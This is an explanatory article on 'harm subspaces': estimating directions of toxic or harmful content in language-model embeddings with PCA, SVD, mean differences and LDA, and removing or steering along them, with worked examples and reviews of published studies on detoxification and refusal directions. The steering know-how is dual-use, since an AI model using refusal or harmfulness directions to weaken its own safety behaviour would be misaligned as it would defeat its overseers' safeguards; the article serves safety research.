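# Harm subspaces: finding the main directions of unsafe content in model embeddings and steering away from them

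## Embeddings, directions and the idea of a harm subspace

Language models and image generators represent text and pictures as lists of numbers. A harm subspace is a small set of directions in the space of these lists along which harmful content differs from harmless content. Researchers estimate the directions from examples, usually with principal component analysis or a similar technique. They can then compute how much of a new sentence or prompt lies along those directions and change the model's internal numbers to reduce that amount. The approach grew out of 2016 work on gender stereotypes in word vectors. It depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which is well supported for some properties in some models and poorly supported elsewhere.

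### Embeddings and hidden states

An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents a word, sentence, prompt or image. A list of d numbers gives a point in d-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used word2vec embeddings, which have 300 entries each and cover 3 million English words and phrases from Google News. They scaled the vectors to length one and measured how similar two words are by the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results: a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d. For vectors of length one, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

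A word2vec vector is the same wherever the word turns up. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, the vector depends on the surrounding text. The model cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The embedding of one token at one layer is a hidden state. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update at layer l as a sum:

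hidden state at layer l = hidden state at layer l − 1 + attention term + feed-forward term

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward term comes from a small network that works on each token separately. Attention lets the hidden state of a prompt's last token carry information about the whole prompt, and studies of harm often measure that state.

### The linear representation hypothesis

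In word2vec, the vector from "woman" to "man" nearly matches the vector from "queen" to "king", so something like gender seems to have the same direction across words. The pattern is less consistent than this famous example suggests. GloVe, another set of word embeddings, reportedly solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*).

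The linear representation hypothesis extends the observation to other properties and to hidden states. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) treats a common version of it as a claim to test. In this version, a property corresponds, at least roughly, to one unit vector v, and the dot product h·v of a hidden state h with v only rises or only falls as the property becomes more present in the input. A single hidden state has components along very many directions at once. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the same vector can score high for "tallness", "symmetry" and "peak".

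Theory gives a reason to expect linear structure, at least at the end of the network. A language model turns the context x into a vector λ(x), keeps a vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary, and makes the probability that y comes next proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) (*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, 2026). Moving λ(x) a fixed distance in a fixed direction therefore shifts the log-odds between any two given tokens by the same amount in every context. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) used a simplified model to argue that next-token training by gradient descent promotes linear representations, and they confirmed some of the theory's predictions in LLaMA-2. But this theory covers only the final layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, while experiments keep finding the clearest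 linear structure in the middle of the network. One study in their survey, on refusal, truthfulness and four other properties, got its best results at layer 15 of 28. Nobody has yet explained why the directions have been most useful in layers the theory does not cover.

The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, has counterexamples in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, which represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that is not a direction doesn't contradict it. The supporting cases that Lee and colleagues list include detoxification in GPT2-XL, GPT-J, OPT and LLaMA 3 8B, and harmful behaviour in Claude 3 Sonnet. These models date from 2019 to 2024, and a result for one does not automatically hold for another. The survey therefore recommends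 that every such claim specify the model, layer, feature and evaluation data.

How a feature is defined can greatly affect how well a linear classifier detects it. Linear classifiers trained on the hidden states of OthelloGPT, a small network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, told black discs from white with only 62–75% accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours". Whether harm can be represented as a direction could likewise depend on how one defines harm.

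Good classification also does not prove that a single direction leads from each harmless example to its harmful counterpart, since a flat boundary may separate the two groups even when no such direction exists. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) draws this distinction for image models. A property that a classifier can read from a hidden state may not affect what the model writes. Showing that it does requires changing the hidden state and observing the output.

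A property may also need more than one direction, which is why the term is harm *subspace*. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the circle of weekdays is compatible with a linear account if that account uses a plane instead of a line.

### Projection and remainder

A subspace is the set of all vectors that one can reach by scaling and adding a few given vectors. It is convenient to describe it by an orthonormal basis, that is, by vectors v₁, …, v_k that each have length one and stand at right angles to one another. Write them side by side as the columns of a matrix V with d rows and k columns. The matrix

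P = VVᵀ

is then the projector onto the subspace. Applied to a hidden state h, it first takes the k dot products of h with the basis vectors and then rebuilds a vector from them:

Ph = (h·v₁)v₁ + … + (h·v_k)v_k

Ph is the part of h inside the subspace. The remainder is (I − P)h = h − Ph, where I is the identity matrix. The remainder is perpendicular to every direction in the subspace.

As an example, h = (2, 1) can be projected onto the one-dimensional subspace along v = (0.6, 0.8). The length of v is one, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The dot product of h and v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the projection is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from h leaves the remainder (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to v because their dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The squared length of h is 5, the sum of 4 for the projection and 1 for the remainder, so four fifths of the squared length lay along v.

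If v were a harm direction, replacing h with (0.8, −0.6) would be the simplest form of projection removal. This replacement removes the whole component along v, whether that component came from harm or from a harmless property that shares the direction.

### What PCA and SVD compute

The basis has to come from data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a collection of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The first k of these directions, called principal components, can serve as the columns of V.

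Singular value decomposition (SVD) can compute the main directions in a set of vectors. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix X, SVD factorises it as X = UDVᵀ. The columns of V are orthonormal directions, and the diagonal matrix D holds the singular values, which measure how much of the data lies along each direction, largest first. The leading direction is the unit vector that maximises the sum of squared dot products with the rows of X.

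PCA subtracts the average vector from every row before the factorisation, a step called centring, and a plain SVD does not. For difference vectors, this can change the result completely. Suppose that two harmful sentences differ from their harmless counterparts by (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5). SVD without centring returns (1, 0) as the leading direction, which is what the two differences share. Centring subtracts their average, (3, 0), and leaves (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), so PCA returns (0, 1), which is only how the two pairs differ from each other. Anyone who wants the common difference between harmful and harmless text has to keep centring from removing it.

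Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided the problem in their general algorithm by subtracting each pair's midpoint from both word vectors. "She" and "he" then become plus and minus half of their difference, which preserves the direction that the pairs share.

PCA also depends on how one measures length. Multiplying one coordinate of every vector by ten may turn the leading component towards that coordinate. Yao and colleagues observe that taking a difference of averages does not require a measure of length.

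### From gender to toxicity

Bolukbasi and colleagues computed difference vectors for ten gendered word pairs, including she–he, woman–man and daughter–son. The vectors were far from parallel, partly because some words have other meanings ("man" is also a verb, as in "man a station"). But the first principal component explained much more of the variance than any other, whereas for sets of ten random vectors the variance explained declined only gradually from one component to the next. An occupation's position along the she–he direction also correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how gender-stereotyped it was.

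The method then subtracted the gender component from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescaled the results to length one. It kept the gender component of "grandmother". This required a list of the words to neutralise, which is feasible for a vocabulary but not for sentences, because their number is unlimited. By June 2020, *Identifying Interpretable Word Vector Subspaces With Principal Component Analysis* (Zhao, 2020) had proposed a version of the method for any topic of interest, still at the level of words.

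In *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) extended debiasing to sentences. They collected natural sentences from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit and other sources, swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she", and embedded both versions with BERT and ELMo, two text encoders from 2018. They ran PCA on the embeddings and subtracted the projection onto the resulting subspace from every sentence embedding, because they could not identify the neutral sentences. Their formula subtracts the male average from the male sentences and the female average from the female ones. Taken literally, this removes the average difference between the groups before PCA, so the components describe variation within each group.

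Measured bias in BERT nevertheless fell. The tests compare how close sentences about topics such as careers and family are to male and to female terms, with 0 meaning no difference. The average size of the effect over six tests fell from 0.354 to 0.256, though one of the six got worse, going from 0.108 to −0.437. Accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews dropped from 92.7% to 89.1%. The paper also warns, citing Gonen and Goldberg, that tests of this type can detect bias but cannot show that it has gone.

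Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, then applied the debiasing method to abusive language in BERT. Sudhakar (2021), in *Detoxification of Pretrained Language Models through Subspace Transformation*, reported a common toxic subspace in BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet. Toxic words are harder to pair than gendered ones, because "idiot" has no polite counterpart in the way that "he" has "she". Detoxification also aims to remove toxicity fully, whereas gender debiasing aims for a sentence midway between male and female.

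### Three things called harm

Toxicity is a property of the wording itself. Wang and colleagues borrow a definition of toxicity as any rude language that would make someone leave a conversation. This includes insults but not a polite request for help with a poisoning.

That request is harmful because of what the person wants done. Conversely, a harmless prompt can contain alarming words. Zhao and colleagues give the example of asking how to "kill the lights" in a room.

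A harmful output is defined by what the model produces, so it can follow an innocent prompt. Wang and colleagues note that in RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentences cut in half, the toxicity was generally in only one half, so a clean opening can have a toxic continuation. A harmful output also doesn't need to contain rude words. The training sets in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) include bad medical advice, risky financial advice and subtle misinformation.

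Refusal is different again, though researchers have often treated its direction as the direction for harm. Zhao and colleagues separated the two in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They computed a harmfulness direction as the average hidden state of harmful requests minus that of harmless ones, at the last token of the request, and a refusal direction at the last token of the whole input. They then added to harmless requests a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction moved the answer from "No" towards "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction could leave it at "No".

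*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar split in a multilingual model, where the cosine between the harm direction and the change that accompanies refusal stayed within 0.10 of zero at every layer. The steering experiment is stronger evidence than this near-zero cosine, which is weak on its own because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular.

A subspace captures whatever the labels on its examples mark. Labels for rude comments yield directions for rudeness, which may not help with harm that a text implies without stating. Labels for harmful requests yield different directions, and these can carry over between languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) built a harmfulness subspace from labelled requests in widely used languages, fitted a classifier on it with some examples from one less-used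 language, and tested it on others. With Gemma, the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 at best, was 0.912 on the same language and 0.908 on different ones. With Llama, it fell from 0.804 to 0.628.

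## Finding harmful directions from matched pairs of examples

Harmful texts usually differ from harmless ones in topic, length and style as well as in harm, so directions estimated by comparing the two groups may reflect any of these differences. Researchers usually address this with contrast pairs, each made up of a harmful example and a harmless one that are otherwise as similar as possible. Subtracting one embedding from the other then cancels most of what the two examples share. Bolukbasi and colleagues could use pairs such as "mother" and "father", whose definitions differ mainly in gender, but harmful sentences rarely have ready-made counterparts, so researchers have to construct them.

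### The procedure

A typical study goes through five steps:

1. Build N contrast pairs.
2. Run both members of each pair through the model and record their embeddings at the same layer, hᵢ⁺ for the harmful member of pair i and hᵢ⁻ for the harmless one.
3. Subtract to get the difference vector tᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻.
4. Stack the N difference vectors as the rows of a matrix T.
5. Decompose T with SVD or PCA and keep the first k directions, v₁, …, v_k, as the harm subspace.

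The pairs are needed only to find the subspace. A new sentence has no harmless partner, so its true difference vector is unknown, and the projection Ph estimates it.

### A worked example

Suppose that embeddings have only two coordinates, the first for topic (politics on the right, sport on the left) and the second for harm. There are two pairs:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
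| Politics | (3.2, 1) | (3, 0) | (0.2, 1) |
| Sport | (−3.2, 1) | (−3, 0) | (−0.2, 1) |

The harmful vector is exactly 1 higher than its partner in both pairs, so the correct harm direction is the vertical axis. PCA on all four embeddings misses this direction because topic varies far more than harm here. The average embedding is (0, 0.5). After PCA subtracts it, the squared first coordinates add up to 38.48, the squared second coordinates add up to 1, and the cross-products cancel. The first principal component is therefore the topic axis, which accounts for 38.48/39.48 = 97.5% of the variance.

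Taking differences removes nearly all of the topic, leaving (0.2, 1) and (−0.2, 1). But PCA on these differences still returns the topic axis, because it first subtracts their average, (0, 1). That leaves (0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 0), which vary only in topic. SVD without centring skips this subtraction, so the squared coordinates add up to 0.08 for topic and 2 for harm. The leading direction is therefore the harm axis, with 96% of the total squared length.

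A short identity explains the reversal. The directions that SVD returns are the eigenvectors of TᵀT, which is the sum of the products tᵢtᵢᵀ. If m is the average difference, centring replaces this matrix by

Σ(tᵢ − m)(tᵢ − m)ᵀ = Σtᵢtᵢᵀ − N·mmᵀ

In the example, the first matrix on the right has 0.08 and 2 on its diagonal, and the subtracted term has 0 and 2, so only the topic entry, 0.08, remains. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) makes the general point that if the average lies along the leading uncentred direction, centring removes that direction and every later one moves up a place, as the topic axis does here.

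One way around the problem is to add a sign-reversed copy of each difference. The average is then zero, so centring changes nothing, and TᵀT doubles, which leaves its eigenvectors unchanged. The midpoint subtraction that Bolukbasi and colleagues used gives the same directions. Randomly choosing which member of each pair comes first also works roughly, if there are enough pairs to bring the average close to zero.

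Even without centring, SVD can return the topic axis if the pairs are badly matched. If the topic mismatch were 1.5 instead of 0.2, the differences would be (1.5, 1) and (−1.5, 1). Their sum of squares would be 4.5 for topic and 2 for harm, so uncentred SVD would pick topic. A plain average would still give (0, 1), because the two mismatches cancel, but the average would also fail if the harmful member of every pair leaned towards politics.

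### Centring in practice

In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) point out that if every pair differs by exactly the same vector, PCA on the differences cannot find a direction, because there is no variance to rank. They also tested a real model, Llama-7B-Chat (2023), by steering it with several kinds of direction and measuring how often it chose the answer that showed a target behaviour. For refusal, the average difference gave 90% accuracy and the first principal component of the differences gave 64%. The average did better on all seven behaviours tested. In their plots for corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction), the two groups of embeddings differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one PCA found.

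*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports the opposite ranking, with PCA on positive-minus-negative differences the strongest method in its main comparison, which included Gemma-2-9B-IT. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the two studies may have used the same name for different calculations. Im and Li define their component as the direction of highest variance among the differences, which implies centring. An implementation that skips the centring or mixes the signs would compute something else. The two studies also took activations from different places, so centring is only one possible explanation.

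*EasySteer* (2025), a toolkit for steering language models, lets users choose between "Center PCA", which subtracts each pair's midpoint before applying PCA, and "Diff PCA", which applies PCA to the raw differences. Because v and −v are equally good principal components, the toolkit compares the average projections of the positive and negative examples onto v and flips v if the positive average is lower.

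Some newer methods keep the average on purpose. For each class of prompts, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) builds a matrix that contains both the spread within the class and the distance of the class from the overall mean, the same two terms that the identity above separates. A direction can then count because of either term.

### Toxic comments with the toxic words masked

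In 2021, Wang and colleagues tried the paired procedure on abusive comments in BERT. To make a harmless partner for each toxic comment, they replaced one token at a time with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word, and ran a toxicity classifier on every version. They kept the version with the lowest toxicity score and repeated the process on its remaining tokens until the predicted probability of toxicity fell below 0.25. If the cosine similarity to the original began to drop, they discarded the case. In "You're a complete idiot if that's what you think", the procedure masked only "idiot". It sometimes missed a word, as in a comment that used "pathetic" twice, where it masked only the first.

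Many toxicity classifiers flag harmless mentions of minority groups and would have masked the groups' names. Wang and colleagues therefore used a classifier by Dixon and colleagues, whose training data balanced mentions of these groups between toxic and harmless comments.

They embedded both versions of each comment, took the differences, added a sign-reversed copy of each difference, and ran PCA. They had considered using the differences with one sign only, but that would have required centring. They would then have had to apply an average from the training comments to every new sentence, which it might not have fitted.

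PCA returned 32 components, of which they kept seven, using two criteria. Let w⁺ be the embedding of a toxic comment and w⁻ that of its masked copy. Removing a component v from the toxic comment subtracts w⁺·v along v, but the true difference between the two embeddings along v is w⁺·v − w⁻·v. The removal therefore overshoots by w⁻·v, the masked copy's own component along v. The first criterion requires this error to be small. The second requires the error in the opposite conversion, from harmless to toxic, to be large, and that error is w⁺·v in size. Together, the criteria favour directions along which toxic comments lie far from zero and masked ones close to it. Projection removal needs such directions because it sets the component to zero whatever its value in harmless text.

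The rule alone picked all seven components for the Wikipedia comments. It needed manual tuning after the third component for Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments, and after the second for RealToxicityPrompts. Wang and colleagues tuned it on the same validation sentences they used for the within-dataset results, so the results across datasets are the fairer test.

For each dataset, they trained a single-layer linear classifier on BERT's unmodified embeddings. They then removed the subspace from the embeddings of 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless sentences and counted how many of each the classifier labelled toxic.

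| Subspace from | Tested on | Toxic sentences labelled toxic | Harmless sentences labelled toxic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Civil Comments | 834 → 0 | 300 → 0 | 0.767 → 0.500 |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 867 → 14 | 134 → 6 | 0.867 → 0.557 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | RealToxicityPrompts | 890 → 98 | 216 → 22 | 0.837 → 0.538 |
| Civil Comments | Wikipedia | 867 → 1 | 134 → 0 | 0.867 → 0.501 |
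| Civil Comments | RealToxicityPrompts | 890 → about 29 | 216 → 3 | 0.837 → 0.513 |
| Wikipedia | Civil Comments | 834 → 3 | 300 → 0 | 0.767 → 0.502 |
| Wikipedia | RealToxicityPrompts | 890 → 37 | 216 → 4 | 0.837 → 0.516 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Civil Comments | 834 → 42 | 300 → 13 | 0.767 → 0.515 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Wikipedia | 867 → 170 | 134 → 23 | 0.867 → 0.574 |

The published accuracy of 0.557 for Wikipedia looks like an error, since counts of 14 and 6 imply 0.504. Either way, toxic predictions almost vanish, even when the subspace comes from a different dataset. The singular values fall steeply, from 64.8 for the first Wikipedia component to 21.0 for the second. So the differences between toxic comments and their masked copies are concentrated in a few directions, and the three datasets share much of this structure.

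It is harder to say whether those directions represent toxicity. Every harmless partner contains more mask tokens than its toxic original, so the pairs also differ consistently in their number of mask tokens. The researchers could have measured how much of the subspace comes from this difference by masking random harmless words as a control. The same classifier also did the masking for all three datasets, which could make their subspaces more similar than toxicity in general would. Masking can only capture toxicity that depends on particular words, a limitation that matters later for implicit harm.

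The test has a weakness, because a classifier that labels everything harmless also scores 0.5 on a balanced set, and this is close to what happened. A linear classifier scores a sentence by a dot product with fixed weights. If all sentences have a similar component along v, removing v shifts every score by about the same amount, and the predictions can flip together even though toxic sentences still score higher than harmless ones. Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that such shifts occur. Removing only the fifth Wikipedia component changed the embeddings very little (the average cosine with the originals was 0.983), yet toxic predictions rose from 1,001 to 1,978 in a set of 2,000. The removal is very unlikely to have made a thousand harmless comments toxic. Training a new classifier on the modified embeddings would have shown whether the information was still there, but the study did not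 do this.

Removing the subspace evidently took out much more than the toxic words had added, although Wang and colleagues conclude that one can separate toxicity from a sentence without significantly altering its meaning. Masking the toxic words left an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97 with the original sentence, while removing the subspace left only 0.68 to 0.81 across datasets. They also measured how far the removed part was from the true difference, as a multiple of the length of the true differences. This error was 1.49 for Civil Comments, 1.71 for Wikipedia and 2.35 for RealToxicityPrompts, whereas subtracting nothing would have scored exactly 1.

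Wang and colleagues deliberately generated no text in the study, because they could not have told whether the subspace or the decoding step was responsible for any improvement. The results therefore describe how a classifier responds to altered BERT embeddings and don't show what a language model would write.

### What subtraction cancels

A statistical model of the embeddings makes the assumptions behind the procedure explicit. Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025) give one in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, where DPO stands for direct preference optimisation, a way of training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. Their own method, ProFS, finds a toxic subspace at each layer and edits the model's weights to remove it. They assume that the embeddings of a toxic text and its harmless partner have this form:

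x⁺ = a⁺μ + Bf + Cg + u⁺

x⁻ = a⁻μ + Cg + u⁻

The vector μ is the average embedding of the corpus, which mostly reflects common words and punctuation. The numbers a⁺ and a⁻ determine how much of μ each text contains. The columns of B are the toxic directions, and f gives the amount of each in this text. The columns of C are the context directions, which represent what the text is about, and g gives the amount of each. The last term is noise.

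Subtracting the second line from the first gives

x⁺ − x⁻ = (a⁺ − a⁻)μ + Bf + (u⁺ − u⁻)

The context cancels because the model assumes it is identical in both texts. The common-word part remains whenever a⁺ and a⁻ differ, and the two noise terms also remain.

The next step removes the common-word part by projecting every difference onto the directions perpendicular to μ, which in practice is the average of the harmless embeddings. Uppaal and colleagues call this "centering", but it differs from the centring in PCA, which subtracts the average difference. ProFS removes only the part of each difference that lies along μ, so the rest of the shared difference between toxic and harmless text survives. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) follows ProFS but describes the step only as "mean-centering", so one has to check the formulas to tell which operation is meant.

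Without this step, μ can dominate the decomposition. In GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, Uppaal and colleagues found that the leading uncentred singular vector of the toxic embeddings almost coincided with their average. The same was true of the harmless embeddings, and the two averages nearly coincided with each other. Editing the model without the projection impaired its use of ordinary words and made its continuations nonsensical. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 29.7 to 94.9, compared with 32.5 when the projection was included.

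The weak point is the assumption that both texts in a pair have identical context. The pairs that Uppaal and colleagues used for editing start from Wikipedia text, and a generator steered towards toxicity wrote the toxic versions. The two versions begin alike and then diverge. In one pair, the harmless text is about netball associations' duty to investigate a scandal, while the supposedly toxic version is about the World Netball Federation's upcoming World Series and isn't toxic. For a pair like this, the context terms differ, and their difference ends up in T along with the toxicity.

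Wrongly ordered pairs do much less damage. Swapping the labels of a pair turns tᵢ into −tᵢ but leaves tᵢtᵢᵀ unchanged, so the singular vectors stay the same. This is only approximately true for ProFS, because swapped labels also put some toxic texts into the average that defines μ, but the toxic and non-toxic averages are so similar that this hardly matters. SVD therefore finds the directions along which partners differ most, without using any information about which member of a pair is harmful.

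### Noise and weak signals

After the projection, T is the sum of a signal matrix S, which contains only toxicity, and a noise matrix G. Without noise, the first k singular vectors would span the toxic subspace exactly (apart from any toxicity along μ, which the projection has removed). With noise, the error has an upper limit:

‖P̂ − P*‖ ≤ C_k‖G‖ / σ_k(S)

P̂ is the projector the method computes, and P* is the projector onto the true toxic subspace. When both subspaces have k dimensions, the left side is the sine of the largest angle between them. It is 0 when the subspaces coincide and 1 when some direction in one is perpendicular to all of the other. ‖G‖ measures the noise along its strongest direction, C_k is a constant, and σ_k(S) is the k-th singular value of the signal.

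The k-th singular value belongs to the weakest of the k toxic directions. If two directions have singular values of 60 and 6, the bound for both together is ten times looser than the bound for the stronger one alone, ignoring constants. A subspace may therefore capture blatant insults well and still be unreliable in its later dimensions.

More pairs help, up to a point. Uppaal and colleagues analyze the case of one toxic direction of fixed strength, with independent random noise in every entry. The limit on the error is proportional to 1/√N + 1/√d, where N is the number of pairs and d is the length of the embeddings. GPT-2 medium has d = 1,024, so the sum is 0.17 for 50 pairs and 0.08 for 500. In their experiments, a subspace from 50 pairs overlapped strongly with one from 500, while a random matrix had almost no overlap.

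That calculation assumes the noise is independent from pair to pair, but mismatches in topic or style may not be. If the toxic examples are regularly more informal than their harmless partners, informality adds to T in the same direction each time, and its contribution grows with N as fast as that of toxicity. More pairs of the same kind then make the estimate more stable but no closer to toxicity. The estimates from 50 and 500 pairs would therefore agree whether or not informality was mixed in.

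The signal can also be weak because the layer represents little toxicity. Duan and colleagues change the toxic term in the model to αBf, where α is small at such layers. A small α shrinks σ_k(S) and loosens the limit, even with the same pairs. In their experiments with 500 pairs, the words nearest to the directions fit this account.

### Reading the directions as words

The output vectors that a language model keeps for the tokens in its vocabulary can help to interpret a direction. Taking the dot product of a singular vector with each of them and listing the highest-scoring tokens gives a rough idea of what the direction encodes. For layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, using 500 samples, Uppaal and colleagues obtained the following:

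| Vector | Highest-scoring tokens | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| μ | commas, "and", "the", "in" | frequent tokens |
| v₁ | swear words and sexual insults | toxic |
| v₂ | "damn", "really", "kinda", "stupid" and a swear word | toxic |
| v₃ | "disclaimer", "Opinion", "Statement", "Brief" | topics |
| v₄ | "nation", "globalization", "paradigm", "continent", "empire" | topics |

The first vector clearly encodes toxicity. The second is less clear, since "really" and "kinda" aren't toxic, and its word list could equally well describe casual speech. The third and fourth encode topics, which should have cancelled under the factor model but probably didn't because the paired examples were imperfectly matched. Keeping four directions instead of two would mean treating talk of nations and empires as harmful.

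A second sample of 500 gave similar results, with "religions", "ideologies" and "democracies" on the fourth vector. At layer 16, the third vector also had sexual and criminal terms among its top tokens, mixed with "nearby" and "adjoining", and Uppaal and colleagues classed it as toxic. Their main GPT-2 experiments used two directions at every edited layer, which fits layer 14 but leaves out this third vector at layer 16.

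Duan and colleagues ran the same check on the top direction at each layer of Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small 2025 model. At layers 21 and 22, the tokens were almost all swear words. At layer 0 they included "selected" and "message". Layer 12, near the middle, gave fragments of words such as "municipal" and "international", and the tokens at layer 27 included "Conference", "Broadcasting" and "Historic". The top direction at a layer can therefore have no visible connection to toxicity.

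To filter out such directions, Duan and colleagues collect candidates from all layers and score each by the share of its top tokens that appear on a list of bad words. They keep those that score well above average and run PCA on them to get one subspace for the whole network. The word list makes the selection less arbitrary but biases it toward directions for swearing. Duan and colleagues note that another signal, such as a classifier's scores or indicators of implicit bias, could replace the list.

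They also argue that toxic directions are shared across layers. As evidence, they added 100 times a direction from layer 20 to the average hidden states at layers 0 and 27, and the top tokens at both layers became swear words. This is weak support because the method ranks tokens using the same output vectors at every layer, so a large enough multiple of any direction will determine the top tokens at any layer. The cosine similarities are more informative. The top directions at layers 20 and 21 are nearly identical, while several other layers have toxic directions that differ from one another.

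## Other ways to find the directions, and how many there are

Contrast pairs take work to build, and many datasets contain unpaired harmful and harmless texts, or texts that nobody has labelled. Researchers use other estimators in these cases. Each optimises something different, so two of them can return different directions from the same model. Their estimates of how many directions harm occupies also differ widely.

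### The mean difference

The simplest alternative averages the embeddings of each group and subtracts one average from the other:

v = μ_harm − μ_safe

This method needs labeled texts, but they don't have to be paired. If they are paired, v equals the average of the pairwise differences, so pairing doesn't change the formula. It only helps balance topic and style between the two groups. Removing the component along v from every embedding makes the two groups' averages equal.

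The method returns only one direction, even if harm has several. Without matched pairs, that direction also includes any average difference in topic, length or style between the groups.

### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the mean difference for variation within each class:

v ∝ S_W⁻¹(μ_harm − μ_safe)

S_W is the within-class scatter matrix, which measures how much the texts vary around their class average. v is the direction with the largest ratio of the gap between the classes to the spread within them. LDA needs labels too, and enough examples to estimate S_W.

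Suppose the harmful texts in the earlier worked example are more often about politics, so the class averages differ by 1 in both topic and harm. The mean difference, (1, 1), then points halfway between the two axes. If the variance within each class is 9 for topic and 0.25 for harm, and the two are uncorrelated, LDA divides each coordinate by its variance and gets (0.11, 4), which is almost the harm axis. The correction works because topic varies so much within both classes. A quirk shared by every harmful text and no harmless text would vary very little within each class, so LDA would give it more weight.

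Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, fitted an LDA direction at every layer of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their detector takes the cosine between a prompt's last hidden state and the direction at each layer, summarises this sequence in seven numbers, and passes them to a small classifier. They then swapped in other directions and left the rest alone. The F1 scores, here out of 100, were as follows:

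| Direction | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| PCA on the residuals of the harmful class | 85.4 | 85.1 | 88.1 |
| Mean difference | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| LDA | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

This test isn't very sensitive to the choice of estimator. LDA beats the mean difference by only 0.5 to 0.8 points, and even PCA on the harmful class alone, which (taken literally) finds how harmful prompts differ from one another, comes within half a point of the mean difference. The high scores for random directions also suggest that much of the performance comes from the trained classifier. The later discussion of implicit harm compares the estimators on combinations of images and text.

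Inverting S_W made a much bigger difference. With a few hundred examples in 4,096 dimensions, the matrix has no inverse at all. Even when it has one, inversion magnifies the directions with the smallest variances, which are also the hardest to estimate. The usual remedy is Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the matrix with a multiple of the identity:

S = (1 − α)S_W + α(tr(S_W)/d)I

Here tr(S_W) is the sum of the diagonal entries, and a formula sets α from the data. Without regularisation, F1 on Llama fell from 86.3 to 61.3, well below the score for random directions. With only 100 training samples, the raw inverse scored 52.1 and Ledoit–Wolf 79.6. Mohammad and Bayazıt recommend Ledoit–Wolf particularly when data are scarce, but a simpler fix, adding a small constant to the diagonal, scored higher in their 100-sample test, at 81.7.

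The paper attributes the collapse to having far fewer examples than dimensions. That can't fully explain the score of 61.3, which came from the full training set, a larger sample than the 10,000-example subset it also tested. Directions with almost no variance, or numerical error, may have contributed.

An LDA direction is suited to detecting harm but can be a bad choice for removing it. Suppose that embeddings have two coordinates, topic and harm, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8 within each class. If the class averages differ only in harm, by (0, 1), LDA returns a multiple of (−0.8, 1). It includes topic because subtracting topic cancels some of the noise in harm. But removing this direction from the embeddings changes the difference between the averages to about (0.49, 0.39). About 39% of the harm gap remains, and the averages now also differ in topic.

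### PCA without labels

Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, wanted to clean a dataset before fine-tuning a model on it, that is, training the model further. They had no labels to say which examples were harmful. Their method subtracts the average from all the embeddings, applies SVD, and scores example i by its squared projections on the top k singular vectors:

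sᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ (zᵢ·vⱼ)²

It then discards every example that scores above a threshold. It uses labels only to choose k and the threshold, on 100 held-out examples.

This calculation finds the direction of greatest variance, whether or not it relates to harm. Choi and colleagues assume that the harmful examples are outliers, farther from the centre than the harmless ones, so that this direction points towards them. To see when this can hold, let λ be the share of harmful examples and δ the harmful average minus the harmless average. Centring the data puts the harmful average at (1 − λ)δ and the harmless one at −λδ, and the gap between them adds λ(1 − λ)‖δ‖² to the variance along δ.

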